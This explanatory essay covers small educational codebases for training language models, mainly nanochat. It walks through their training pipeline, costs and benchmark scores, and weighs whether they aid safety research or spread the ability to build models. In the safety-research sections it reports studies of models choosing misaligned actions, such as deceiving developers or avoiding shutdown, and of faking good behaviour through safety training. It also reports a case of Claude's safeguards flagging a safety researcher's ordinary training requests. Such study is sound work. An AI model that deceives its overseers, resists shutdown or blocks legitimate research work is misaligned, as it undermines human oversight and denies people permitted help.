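# Minimal educational codebases for training language models, and their effect on who can build capable models

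## What the codebases are and how they train a model

Minimal educational codebases are short, readable programs that train a language model from start to finish. They are meant for teaching, so one person can read all of the code, change it and run it on a rented machine. The best known are minGPT, nanoGPT, llm.c and nanochat, all by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later started the education company Eureka Labs. There are three views of how these programs affect AI safety. One is that they mainly open safety research to people outside the large laboratories, who can now build a model themselves and inspect every step. Another is that they mainly spread the ability to build powerful models, including to people who would misuse them. The third is that they change little either way, because people are limited by scarce chips, data and experience rather than by a lack of readable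 code.

Most published arguments about openness in AI concern open weights, the finished parameters of a model that anyone may download and run. Training code provides a procedure for extracting knowledge, such as chemistry or programming, from text with a great deal of computing, but doesn't contain that knowledge itself. Arguments about weights may still hold for code, but this needs to be checked.

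### From minGPT to nanochat

A language model predicts text using a fixed arrangement of calculations and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. All of Karpathy's codebases follow the design of OpenAI's GPT models. These are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from the positions before it. GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019 and whose largest version has about 1.6 billion parameters, is the standard of comparison for the small codebases.

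minGPT appeared in 2020 as a compact rewrite of the GPT design in PyTorch, the usual software library for neural networks. Its example projects are classroom exercises: one trains a model to add numbers, another trains a model to imitate a text file letter by letter. nanoGPT followed at the end of 2022. In the README, the front page of the code, for *nanoGPT*, Karpathy describes it as a rewrite of minGPT that "prioritizes teeth over education". One file of about 300 lines defines the model and another of about 300 lines trains it, and together they reproduce the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in about four days on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips. The programmer Simon Willison, whose blog has followed these releases, put the total at about 600 lines of Python in a note of January 2023 (Willison (2023), in *nanoGPT*).

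llm.c, from 2024, dispenses with PyTorch altogether. It is about 4,000 lines of C and CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's chips directly, and as Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, noted, it trained that same small GPT-2 in an hour and a half. The run used 10 billion tokens of public web text, a token being the word or part of a word that a model reads and predicts. Karpathy put the cost of a 350-million-parameter model from the GPT-3 series, trained on that series' 300 billion tokens, at about $2,000.

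These three programs essentially cover only pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token. The resulting model continues documents but does not converse. nanochat, released on 13 October 2025, was the first in the series to produce a chatbot. In its README, *nanochat* (2025), Karpathy calls it "the best ChatGPT that $100 can buy" and gives its size as 8,304 lines in 44 files. He intends it as the final project of LLM101n, a course that Eureka Labs is developing. nanoGPT has since been retired, and its README has directed visitors to nanochat since November 2025, according to RepoPilot, a site that generates summaries of code repositories.

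Sebastian Raschka's LLMs-from-scratch, the companion code to his book on building a language model, also teaches the process chapter by chapter, in notebooks that mostly run on a laptop. Nanochat is a finished program, whereas students in Stanford's course CS336, Language Modeling from Scratch, get little starter code and write the tokenizer, the transformer and the training loop themselves. They then move on to writing faster code for the chips, data filtering and post-training (the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or a specialist). CS336 students probably understand their model better, but they spend a term on it, while a reader of nanochat can have a working model in an afternoon.

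### The pipeline, step by step

nanochat is the most complete of these codebases and the one that matters most to the argument, so it is worth following in detail. The description below starts from the first release. The code has changed a good deal since, and the main differences come up where they arise.

A model works on numbers, so the first script builds a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and numbers them. *Act I* (2026), a programmer's walk through the code, describes the method, byte-pair encoding. The script starts with the 256 possible bytes as the only tokens, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this about 65,000 times. On the text "the then there", the first merge might join t to h and the second th to e, after which "the" takes one token instead of three. The first release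 does this on two billion characters in about a minute and ends with 65,536 tokens.

The tokenizer's vocabulary reflects its training text, which was overwhelmingly English. *NanoChat Speedrun Model* (2025), a rerun of the first release on older A100 chips, compares the tokenizer with GPT-4's. A passage of English news took 375 tokens with nanochat's tokenizer and 387 with GPT-4's, while a passage of Korean took 712 and 364. A nanochat model therefore has to process about twice as many tokens for the same Korean text.

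The next stage is pretraining, in which the network reads stretches of 2,048 tokens and, at every position, assigns a probability to each of the 65,536 possible next tokens. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss at that position is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. For every parameter, the program calculates which direction of change would lower the average loss and moves the parameter slightly in that direction. Each such step covers 524,288 tokens, and the first release takes 21,400 steps. The text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a public selection of educational web pages.

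nanochat reports validation loss, the loss on text that the model did not train on, in bits per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models with different tokenizers comparable. The first release reaches about 0.81, and since a raw byte takes eight bits, its predictions would be good enough to compress ordinary web text nearly tenfold.

At this point, the model is a base model. In the A100 rerun, it continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and then repeated the sentence until it reached its length limit. It incorrectly continued "If yesterday was Friday, then tomorrow will be" with "Friday".

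Post-training in the first release had two passes. The first, midtraining, took about eight minutes and used 568,000 examples. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, lists these as 460,000 conversations from the public SmolTalk dataset, 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 8,000 school mathematics problems. The second pass, supervised fine-tuning, took about seven minutes and used another 21,400 examples. In fine-tuning, the code computes the loss only on the assistant's side of each conversation, so the model learns to produce replies rather than imitate the user.

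Karpathy removed midtraining in early 2026. *Nanochat* (Wang, 2026), a close reading of the code, explains why. The old fine-tuning script put one conversation in each row of data and left the rest of the row empty, which made it too slow to handle many examples, and midtraining was there to compensate for this. Once fine-tuning packed its rows as tightly as pretraining did, it could do both jobs. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the current fine-tuning mixture at about 1.1 million examples, including synthetic spelling exercises and conversations that teach the model its identity.

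*nanochat-d24* (2026) shows how much fine-tuning can change a model's test scores. It is the published record of a 1.38-billion-parameter model that a hobbyist trained on a single gaming card. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 23.9% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a school science quiz with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered 52.6%. The model probably learned the science in pretraining and learned how to answer quiz questions in fine-tuning.

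The last training stage, reinforcement learning, is optional. NVIDIA, which publishes instructions for running nanochat on one machine, goes straight from fine-tuning to the final report. The stage uses only GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. For each problem the model writes several solutions, and a few lines of code look for the final number and award 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. From each reward *r* the program subtracts the average for that problem:

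advantage = *r* − mean(*r*)

The method then raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If four attempts out of sixteen are right, each right one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all sixteen are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is one reason the method does little for a weak model. Wang describes it as plain REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of its family, without the usual additions for stability. It raised the GSM8K score from 4.6% to 7.6% in the first release, and from 10.2% to 16.5% in *nanochat-d24*, which started from a better model.

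Evaluation runs alongside all this. For base models the main score is CORE, an average over 22 tests, and each test enters the average after a correction for luck:

centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that gets 40% on a four-option test therefore has a centred accuracy of 0.20. To test the base model on "The capital of France is", the code appends Paris, London and Berlin in turn and takes the continuation with the lowest loss as the model's answer. After fine-tuning, the code instead compares the probabilities of the letters A to D and picks the highest. This change makes a large difference. In the A100 rerun, the base model had a centred accuracy of 0.53 on ARC-Easy, or about 65% right, but the fine-tuned version, choosing among letters, got 33%. Scores from the two stages should therefore not be compared.

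The last part is a small server and a chat page, written as a single HTML file, where the user talks to the model much as they would to ChatGPT. The server can pass arithmetic to a calculator in the middle of a reply.

### One setting for size

A nanochat user sets only the depth, which is the number of layers in the network, and the code computes the rest, whereas most training software requires dozens of settings. The width of each layer is 64 times the depth. The number of attention heads, the units that draw information from earlier text, is the width divided by 128. For part of the network, the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. The amount of training text is a multiple of the number of parameters. The first release used 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study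 of how best to divide computing between a bigger model and more text. Karpathy later trained a grid of small models and, as Wang reports, found that a ratio of about 10.5 was better for nanochat.

In the first release, the depth *d* determines the model's total number of parameters. Each layer has a width of 64*d* and holds 12 × width² parameters, so the layers together hold 12*d*(64*d*)², or 49,152*d*³. The tables that translate tokens into the network's internal numbers and back add 8,388,608*d*. At depth 20 the total is 560,988,160, which exactly matches the log of the A100 rerun. At depth 32 it is 1.88 billion, the size of a larger model that Karpathy trained for about $800.

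To train a bigger model, a user only has to change the depth setting, download more text and, if the chips run out of memory, use smaller batches. The bigger model costs much more to train, though. Going from depth 20 to depth 40 increases the parameters about sixfold, the training text along with them, and the computing nearly forty times.

### What the code leaves out

Van Duijn and colleagues remark that the proprietary counterparts of nanochat, which has 8,000 lines of code, have millions. Some of the extra code serves products and customers. Much of the rest handles problems that don't arise when training for a few hours on one machine.

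The largest omission is training across many machines. nanochat assumes a single 8×H100 node, which is one rented server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the text and combines its results with the other seven at every step. A frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, does not fit on one chip. Its developers have to split the model into pieces, spread them over thousands of chips and keep all of them busy while data travels between them, and nanochat has no code for this.

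In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained nanochat with DiLoCo, a method for slow connections in which each worker takes many steps alone before the workers average their changes. In pretraining, the workers took 100 steps between averages, which cut the traffic about a hundredfold. Pretraining went smoothly, and the CORE score was only a little lower than the ordinary version's (0.179 against 0.207). But after midtraining, the next stage, the model was at chance on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while the ordinary version got 33%. Going back to ordinary training for the later stages did not repair the damage. The experiment covered one model size and one set of DiLoCo settings, and laboratories with fast networks don't need the method. It does show that a loss curve can look healthy even when the model has the kind of damage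 an experienced team knows to look for, which becomes fully apparent only in the next stage.

These codebases leave out fault recovery because failures are rare at the scale they run on. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a machine with eight chips runs for about seven months between failures, while a cluster of 16,000 runs for less than three hours. nanochat can save its progress to disk, but at its scale it is sensible to start again after a crash. On the large cluster, software has to detect the failure, swap the machine and resume automatically, many times a week.

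The training data is public, and there is not much of it. The depth-32 model was trained on 37.6 billion tokens, which Wang compares with the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 8B, a model with about four times as many parameters. Laboratories also use text that a codebase can't supply, which they buy, commission from experts or generate with their own models.

Reinforcement learning at scale is the other gap, and it matters more now that laboratories rely on it for reasoning and for agents that carry out long tasks. nanochat's version uses one set of school math problems and checks only the final number. A laboratory needs thousands of varied tasks, automatic graders that are hard to exploit, and systems that can run enormous numbers of attempts in parallel. The nanochat script correctly shows how the algorithm works, but someone who has read it would still have nearly all of that work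 to do.

### The first release in numbers

The standard measure of how much training went into a model is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A good approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the network, and in about twice as many operations on the way back, when the program works out how to adjust it. For the first release:

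*C* ≈ 6 × (561 million) × (11.2 billion) ≈ 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP

The log of the A100 rerun records 3.92 × 10^19 FLOP. The small difference is because nanochat's own count leaves out the table that turns tokens into internal numbers, where the program only looks values up, and includes the compute used to compare tokens with one another. The short formula is enough for most purposes. Applied to Wang's figures for Llama 3 8B, which was never a frontier model, it gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, some 19,000 times the compute used for the first nanochat.

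One can also check the running time. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in nanochat's number format. A hobbyist's model card, *nanochat* (2025), reports that the code achieves about 48% of that peak. At that rate, eight chips need a little under three hours for 3.9 × 10^19 operations. Karpathy's whole run, including post-training and tests, took 3 hours and 51 minutes. At $24 an hour for the machine, it cost $92, or roughly the $100 in the slogan. Later versions produce a better model for less money.

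The scores below are for the chat model after fine-tuning, except for CORE, which is for the base model. The table includes the A100 rerun and the non-DiLoCo run by Acker and colleagues as well as Karpathy's run, because a single run of a small model is weak evidence.

| Test | What it asks for | Guessing | Karpathy's run | A100 rerun | Acker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 22 tests of a base model | 0 | 0.222 | 0.208 | 0.207 |
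| MMLU | exam questions, four options | 25% | 31.5% | 29.6% | 33.0% |
| ARC-Easy | school science, four options | 25% | 38.8% | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science, four options | 25% | 28.1% | 30.5% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics, written answer | 0% | 4.6% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| HumanEval | short Python programs | 0% | 8.5% | 12.2% | 7.4% |

The three runs differ by several points on most tests, in no consistent order, so a gain of two or three points after a change to the code may be due to chance. Their overall performance is similar, though. The model scores a few points above guessing on MMLU, and Karpathy's run solved fewer than 8% of the mathematics problems even with the optional reinforcement learning. Karpathy compares talking to the model to talking to a kindergartener. When Willison asked a copy of it about dogs, it replied that it was a veterinary doctor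 who had worked with more than a thousand dogs.

### Three meanings of "capable"

People who argue about these codebases often say they let anyone build a "capable" model. "Capable" has at least three meanings here, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them.

The weakest meaning of "capable" is "as good as GPT-2", which has an exact test. Karpathy sets the threshold in the 2026 version of the nanochat README at a CORE score of 0.2565, the score of the largest GPT-2. The first release fell short at 0.222, although a depth-26 model costing about $300 narrowly passed, and the current code routinely exceeds the threshold. Matching GPT-2 for so little money is a real achievement, given that Karpathy estimates it cost $43,000 to train in 2019. But GPT-2 was a base model that wrote plausible paragraphs and could not reliably answer a question.

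A stronger meaning is "useful as an assistant", which means that people would choose to rely on the model's answers for some ordinary task. Matching GPT-2 is not enough for this. The $800 model, which has 1.88 billion parameters, comfortably beats GPT-2 with a CORE score of 0.327, but it still often makes up facts, and Karpathy places it far below GPT-5. No single score makes a model useful, and quite a low one may be enough for a narrow job such as sorting messages. But the models that nanochat trains on its intended budget of under $1,000 are not useful as general assistants.

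For proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors, including ones who would misuse it, the most important meaning of "capable" is "able to give real help with serious harm", such as building a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Real help means help beyond what the person could already get from search engines, textbooks and downloadable models, and a useful assistant may provide none. The tests in nanochat's report card do not measure this ability, though a chat model that fails at school arithmetic is not a plausible source of such help. But a model might be dangerous without being generally capable. One trained on a specialised kind of data, such as the genetic sequences of viruses, might be dangerous in the hands of an expert even if it could not hold a conversation, and neither CORE nor MMLU would measure that danger.

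Nanochat also includes no refusal training. The hobbyist's model card warns that the model "has not been trained to refuse harmful requests", but this hardly matters while the model is too weak to help much with them. Someone misusing a company's open weights first has to remove whatever safeguards the company put in, but a much stronger model trained with this code would have none to remove unless its developer had added them.

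## The case that they widen access to safety research

Karpathy has described the purpose of his codebases in similar terms since 2020. In the README for *minGPT*, he wrote that it tries to be "small, clean, interpretable and educational", since most of the GPT code then available was "a bit sprawling". He added research as an aim with nanochat, writing in his announcement that it had "potential to grow into a research harness, or a benchmark" (quoted in *Interesting exchange on the use of AI coding tools*, a Hacker News discussion). In the 2026 README, he adds that accessibility depends on "cognitive complexity" as well as cost, so he leaves out the large configuration systems a reader would have to understand before changing anything.

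Karpathy does not mention AI safety in that README. The safety argument comes from *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a 2021 essay from EleutherAI. Volunteers formed the group, now a non-profit, in July 2020 to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, which OpenAI had just described but not released. The news site InfoQ (2021) attributes the essay to co-founder Connor Leahy, who was answering concerns about misuse of the group's models.

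The essay gives three reasons for releasing such a model. The main reason is that some important safety research "can only be done with access to large, pretrained models". Interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, is the clearest case, because a researcher can't do it through a chat window. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI thought models of that size were safe to study, and wanted the research done before more dangerous ones arrived. The second reason is that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came with the paper describing it, which showed well-funded groups how simple such a model was to build. The third is that restricting models would not protect public debate from manipulation, which troll farms and recommendation algorithms already make easy. Leahy told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that the group's biggest influence would be giving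 access to "more low-resource users, especially academics". But EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

The essay is about the weights of large models, so only part of it applies to code for training small ones. Someone who trains a model with nanochat can inspect the whole model, as EleutherAI wanted, but that model is small. The essay's second reason is closer to the view that these codebases change little. If the GPT-3 paper had already given away the secret, a readable program does little extra harm but may also do little extra good.

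### Questions about how a model was trained

Applied to training code, the argument is that some safety questions are about how a model came to have a trait, and answering them requires control of the training, not just access to the finished weights. On this view, readable code makes the necessary experiments much quicker to run, so more people outside the laboratories can run them and check what the laboratories say.

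One such question is whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. Studying a finished model can't settle this, because there is no otherwise identical model trained without that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, varying only the material about AI. They removed most of that material for one model, and for another they kept it and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the data. They gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

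Geodesic Research, a non-profit, tested the models on questions from sources it had kept out of the synthetic documents. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, compared with 22% for the filtered model and 6% for the one with added good examples. Post-training narrowed the difference but did not remove it. This matters because a model that picked up bad goals early might get through later safety training by faking good behavior, as Geodesic argues in a funding proposal.

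EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) has the same design. The researchers trained an ordinary model and others that differed only in having text related to biological weapons filtered out of their training data. The best filters brought scores on a test of that knowledge close to those from guessing, with little loss in other areas. The filtered models still scored below the ordinary one after the researchers fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, whereas a safeguard added after training failed after a little tampering. However, when the prompt included the relevant passage, the filtered models did nearly as well as the ordinary one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens instead of whole documents.

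Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, listed other questions of this kind for a US Senate forum, including what makes a model repeat long passages of its training text and whether it can work out scientific facts that the text never states (Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*). Answering either requires knowing exactly what text the model was trained on.

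The claim that finished weights are not enough is too strong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 publications that relied on open weights and found that researchers had used the weights to fine-tune models, study their internals and continue pretraining on new text. Even the question about AI discourse did not need full training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples only in the last tenth of base-model training, which a researcher can do to a model that someone else has trained. Geodesic Research has since moved away from full pretraining runs and now works mostly with Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters. Laboratories had also told it that they could adopt changes to that late stage more easily.

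Researchers still can't run some experiments with someone else's weights. Further training can't produce a model that was never trained on a particular text, so any experiment on removing data has to start from scratch. So does any experiment on the order of the training data. Some companies also don't publish the base model. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on both the filtering study and *Alignment Pretraining*, points out that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS is available only after post-training.

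A fine-tuned model can also be a misleading substitute for one trained from scratch. Safety researchers often fine-tune a model to have a known flaw, then test whether their tools can find it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in the model's internal activity that simple tools can read. A tool that finds the flaw in such a model may be detecting those traces, and might miss a flaw that developed gradually throughout training. The case for training from scratch therefore holds, but for fewer questions than its proponents suggest.

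### The time an experiment takes

In its account of the filtering study, EleutherAI says nobody had properly measured such a simple method before because academics and non-profits lacked the money and engineering, while companies had both but kept their methods private for fear of competitors and copyright lawsuits. It urges outsiders to start studying pretraining now that chips are cheaper and tools are better. Minimal codebases are tools of this kind.

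*Publication decisions for large language models*, an analysis of how GPT-3 spread, gives the best estimate of how much time published code saves. Its author estimates that open training code for GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI two months (range one to six) on its 20-billion-parameter model, but would have saved Meta only two weeks on a much larger one, because Meta had more engineers and they were more experienced. These are one person's judgements, and they concern code for training larger models than nanochat can. Still, it seems right that the groups with the fewest engineers gain the most from published code.

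An experiment from August 2026 suggests that researchers can now pretrain a small model in a few hours. *nanochat-d26 ClimbMix base model (973M)*, by Julian Minder, the first author of the fine-tuning paper, documents the control model for a study on planting correlations in pretraining data. The model has 973 million parameters and was trained on 7.35 billion tokens using a single rented server. The formula 6*ND* gives an estimate of 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or about three hours on eight H100 chips. At nanochat's usual $24 an hour, that would cost about $75. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $60,000 at the same rate per chip.

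Minder's treated and untreated models had nearly identical CORE scores (0.2471 and 0.2485), so the planted correlations did not measurably damage general ability. He used the same tokenizer for every model, because retraining it would have spoiled the comparison. "Days" is a fair description of the training time, though designing the treatment and analysing its effects take longer. Minder belonged to a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, so he is not quite the kind of independent outsider this argument is about.

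An outsider could also ask a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, to produce the training code, but the best agents belong to the laboratories. O'Brien reports that the safeguards in Anthropic's Claude Fable have begun to flag his requests for help speeding up training infrastructure, and he thinks this might materially affect his safety research. A public codebase at least gives such a researcher a starting point that no company can withdraw.

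Geodesic says Anthropic's report *Teaching Claude Why* gives too little detail for anyone to replicate its work on preparing a model before reinforcement learning so that it stays well behaved. Geodesic stays outside the AI laboratories partly so that it can publish every detail of its own experiments, and it says that laboratories now use its approach in production. Outsiders with training code can usefully test whether the proposed mechanism exists at all, but they can't verify what a company reports about its own model, and a result from a small model would be weak evidence about that model either way. Training a different model also does not reveal the dangers of closed models, which Biderman told the Senate forum "are just hidden".

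### Teaching, shared baselines and public oversight

Supporters of the access view also expect these codebases to bring new people into the field. EleutherAI offers some precedent. The group's own history, *EleutherAI* (2022), describes its early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and they went on to release some of the largest public models of their time. Minimal codebases make the first step easier. In the university course by van Duijn and colleagues, students train a four-layer nanochat model in runs of at most about eight hours, on their own laptops if they have a suitable chip. They then do a small controlled experiment, splitting fine-tuning into a reasoning stage and a conversation stage and measuring the difference. Karpathy's reply to the suggestion that coding agents make such exercises unnecessary, as quoted by Dubach in *Karpathy's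 Software 3.0 Playbook*, is that "you can't outsource your understanding".

A shared codebase also makes results easier to compare. Biderman complained that the same model gets different scores on the same test in different papers, and said that only open evaluation code, data and experimental details can fix this. Two researchers who start from the same version of nanochat know that their set-ups differ only in what each changed. Karpathy's routine is to change something, train a 12-layer model for about five minutes and look at the curves. Safety researchers can work the same way, although they need repeated runs to detect small effects.

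It is harder to assess whether these codebases improve oversight. EleutherAI aims to educate people about the capabilities, limitations and risks of language models. A legislator's adviser or journalist who has trained even a tiny model will probably ask better questions about data and testing. But working with a model at the level of GPT-2 could also give them a poor idea of what frontier models can do.

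### Why safety might gain more than misuse

The weak point in this argument is that readable code helps every kind of research. Most current work on nanochat is not about safety. According to its README, the main focus is making pretraining faster, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 3.04 hours to 2.02 between late January and early March 2026. Faster training makes safety experiments cheaper, but it also helps anyone who wants a better model for the money. In *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026), Karpathy writes that careful work on small models gives a developer confidence before paying for "the big run". The codebases are therefore good for safety on balance only if they help safety researchers more than others or do little harm.

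These codebases may help safety researchers more than they help others. O'Brien is surprised by how often empirical safety researchers train a model further without replay data, which is text the model has already seen. Their models then forget things and become incoherent, a problem well known to people who work on capabilities. If safety researchers generally know less about training, they have more to learn from a codebase that shows all of it. The large laboratories already have better code and would gain little. But small companies and would-be misusers may know as little as safety researchers do, so this gap in knowledge doesn't by itself show that safety researchers benefit more.

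The better argument is that small models are enough for many safety questions but not for dangerous capability. A safety experiment usually compares two models that differ in one respect, and both can be weak as long as the effect shows up. Misuse depends on how much help a model gives, and the chat version of Minder's untreated model would give very little. In its card, *pretraining priors d26 sft* (2026), Minder puts it at roughly the level of GPT-2. Anyone who wanted help with a crime would do far better to download a stronger model for free, but some safety questions can't be answered with any model available for download.

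This conflicts with EleutherAI's claim, in its own essay, that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. Both claims can be true, but of different questions. Researchers can use small models to test whether a filter removes knowledge, how a planted correlation spreads, or what makes a model memorise text, but not whether a model would deceive its evaluators over a long task. Tice and colleagues, whose models were about twelve times the size of the first nanochat, had to include a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in training so that the models could handle the test format, and even then the models only chose between two written options. Geodesic now suspects that long reinforcement learning is the likely cause of misalignment in frontier models, and it studies this on a 120-billion-parameter model. If Geodesic is right, people with only nanochat and a rented server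 can't study some of the most urgent questions.

Researchers could answer more of these questions with larger models, but those models would help a misuser only if they were better than the open weights already available. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* were big enough to show a clear effect but still far weaker than the best free alternatives. As long as that gap remains, general-purpose models trained by small outside groups should add much more to safety research than to misuse. The argument is weaker for specialised models, such as those trained on viral genomes, because there may be no comparable model to download. Safety research could even help someone build such a model, since a filter made to remove dangerous biological text could also collect it for training.

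## The case that they spread the ability to build powerful models

People have worried that published training code spreads dangerous abilities since GPT-2, before most of these codebases existed. No published author appears to have called for restricting minGPT, nanoGPT, llm.c or nanochat in particular, so the case against them rests on arguments about GPT-2's release, the falling cost of training and the publication of AI research in general. Some of those arguments apply to short teaching programs better than others.

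### GPT-2 and its replicas

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code, citing fears of misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It published a paper, a small version of the model and the code for generating text. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the full model, but hoped that few would at first, giving the field time to discuss what to publish. It then released larger versions one at a time over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on this staged release, explains that the gaps allowed time to analyse the risks and benefits of each size.

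Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, published a full-size replica of GPT-2 that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000, the estimated value of computing that Google had donated. They took the public code for Grover, a model that researchers had built to study machine-written fake news, adapted it to GPT-2's training objective and kept nearly all of Grover's settings. They also rebuilt the dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and published it, and nanoGPT later used it. Their model predicted most standard texts about as well as OpenAI's did.

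Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich, had announced a replica two months earlier. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimated that it took him 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, plus free use of Google's chips. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. CSET recounts that he decided against it a week later, after discussions with OpenAI and other researchers. He still stood by most of his original argument for release, but he had come to think that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then.

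His replica also turned out to be weaker than the smallest model OpenAI had already released. In an *Addendum*, he admitted to several beginner's mistakes in measuring it, such as letting test data mix with training data. He withheld only the full-size model's weights. His training code was already public, with instructions for building the dataset.

According to CSET, many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set a norm. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that if two novices could replicate GPT-2, a great many others could too, so withholding it gave little protection. They also thought people building detectors for machine-written text needed such a model. OpenAI concluded in August that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken with more than five groups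 that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size model at that point. Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs soon afterwards. When OpenAI released its own in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models.

The Brown replica is usually cited as evidence that secrecy doesn't work, but it also supports the worry that publishing training code helps others build powerful models. OpenAI had withheld its training code, and the students managed without it because another group had published similar code. Leahy's failure suggests that code alone is not enough, though, and both projects depended on donated computing.

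GPT-2 turned out to be a poor choice of danger to guard against. Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI at the time, looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He argued that a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. People who now worry about small codebases have the same difficulty.

### The access effect and the performance effect

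GPT-2 became cheap to build within a few years, and the same may happen to more dangerous models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what this does to different groups. In slightly simplified notation:

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing, *h* gives the number of operations that money buys, and *a* gives the performance *p* that those operations produce. Better chips raise *h* and better training methods raise *a*. Both reduce the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance that a given budget buys, so the richest developers can reach higher performance than before (the performance effect).

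Suppose a model's score is log₁₀(spending × efficiency), so multiplying either spending or efficiency by ten adds one point. Suppose also that a dangerous ability appears at a score of 9.

| Efficiency | Hobbyist spending $1,000 | Small company spending $1 million | Laboratory spending $100 million | Cost of reaching 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | $1 billion |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 | $100 million |
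| 1,000 | 6 | 9 | 11 | $1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 12 | 14 | $1,000 |

The falling cost in the last column shows the access effect, and the rising scores in the other columns show the performance effect. The laboratory gets the dangerous ability first and always stays five points ahead of the hobbyist, but the hobbyist still reaches 9.

The laboratory spends 100,000 times as much as the hobbyist, so the hobbyist has to wait until efficiency is 100,000 times what it was when the laboratory reached the ability. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimates that the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the wait would be about twelve and a half years. Pilz and colleagues regard this interval as time for society to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If laboratories keep increasing their spending, they will reach the ability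 sooner and the interval will be longer.

The example assumes that everyone has equally good methods. Pilz and colleagues start from the same assumption but then drop it, because the leading developers increasingly keep their discoveries private. If the hobbyist's methods are ten times less efficient than the laboratory's, the hobbyist waits about two and a half years longer. A public codebase that taught the better methods would remove that delay. The laboratory would gain nothing, since it already has those methods. On this reasoning, good teaching code produces an access effect with hardly any performance effect, which is what people worried about proliferation should fear most. Pilz and colleagues don't discuss teaching code, and their recommendations are mainly about overseeing the largest developers and releasing weights carefully.

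They also consider whether the leaders could use their better models for defence. This might work in computer security, where defenders with a stronger model could find flaws before attackers exploit them with a weaker one. It might not work in biology, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They add that some dangerous models may not need much computing. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP by their figures, which is less than three times as much as the first nanochat run. The comparison shows that a hobbyist's computing budget is sometimes large enough to matter, although running nanochat couldn't produce AlphaFold, which needs different data and a different design.

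### When publishing helps attackers more

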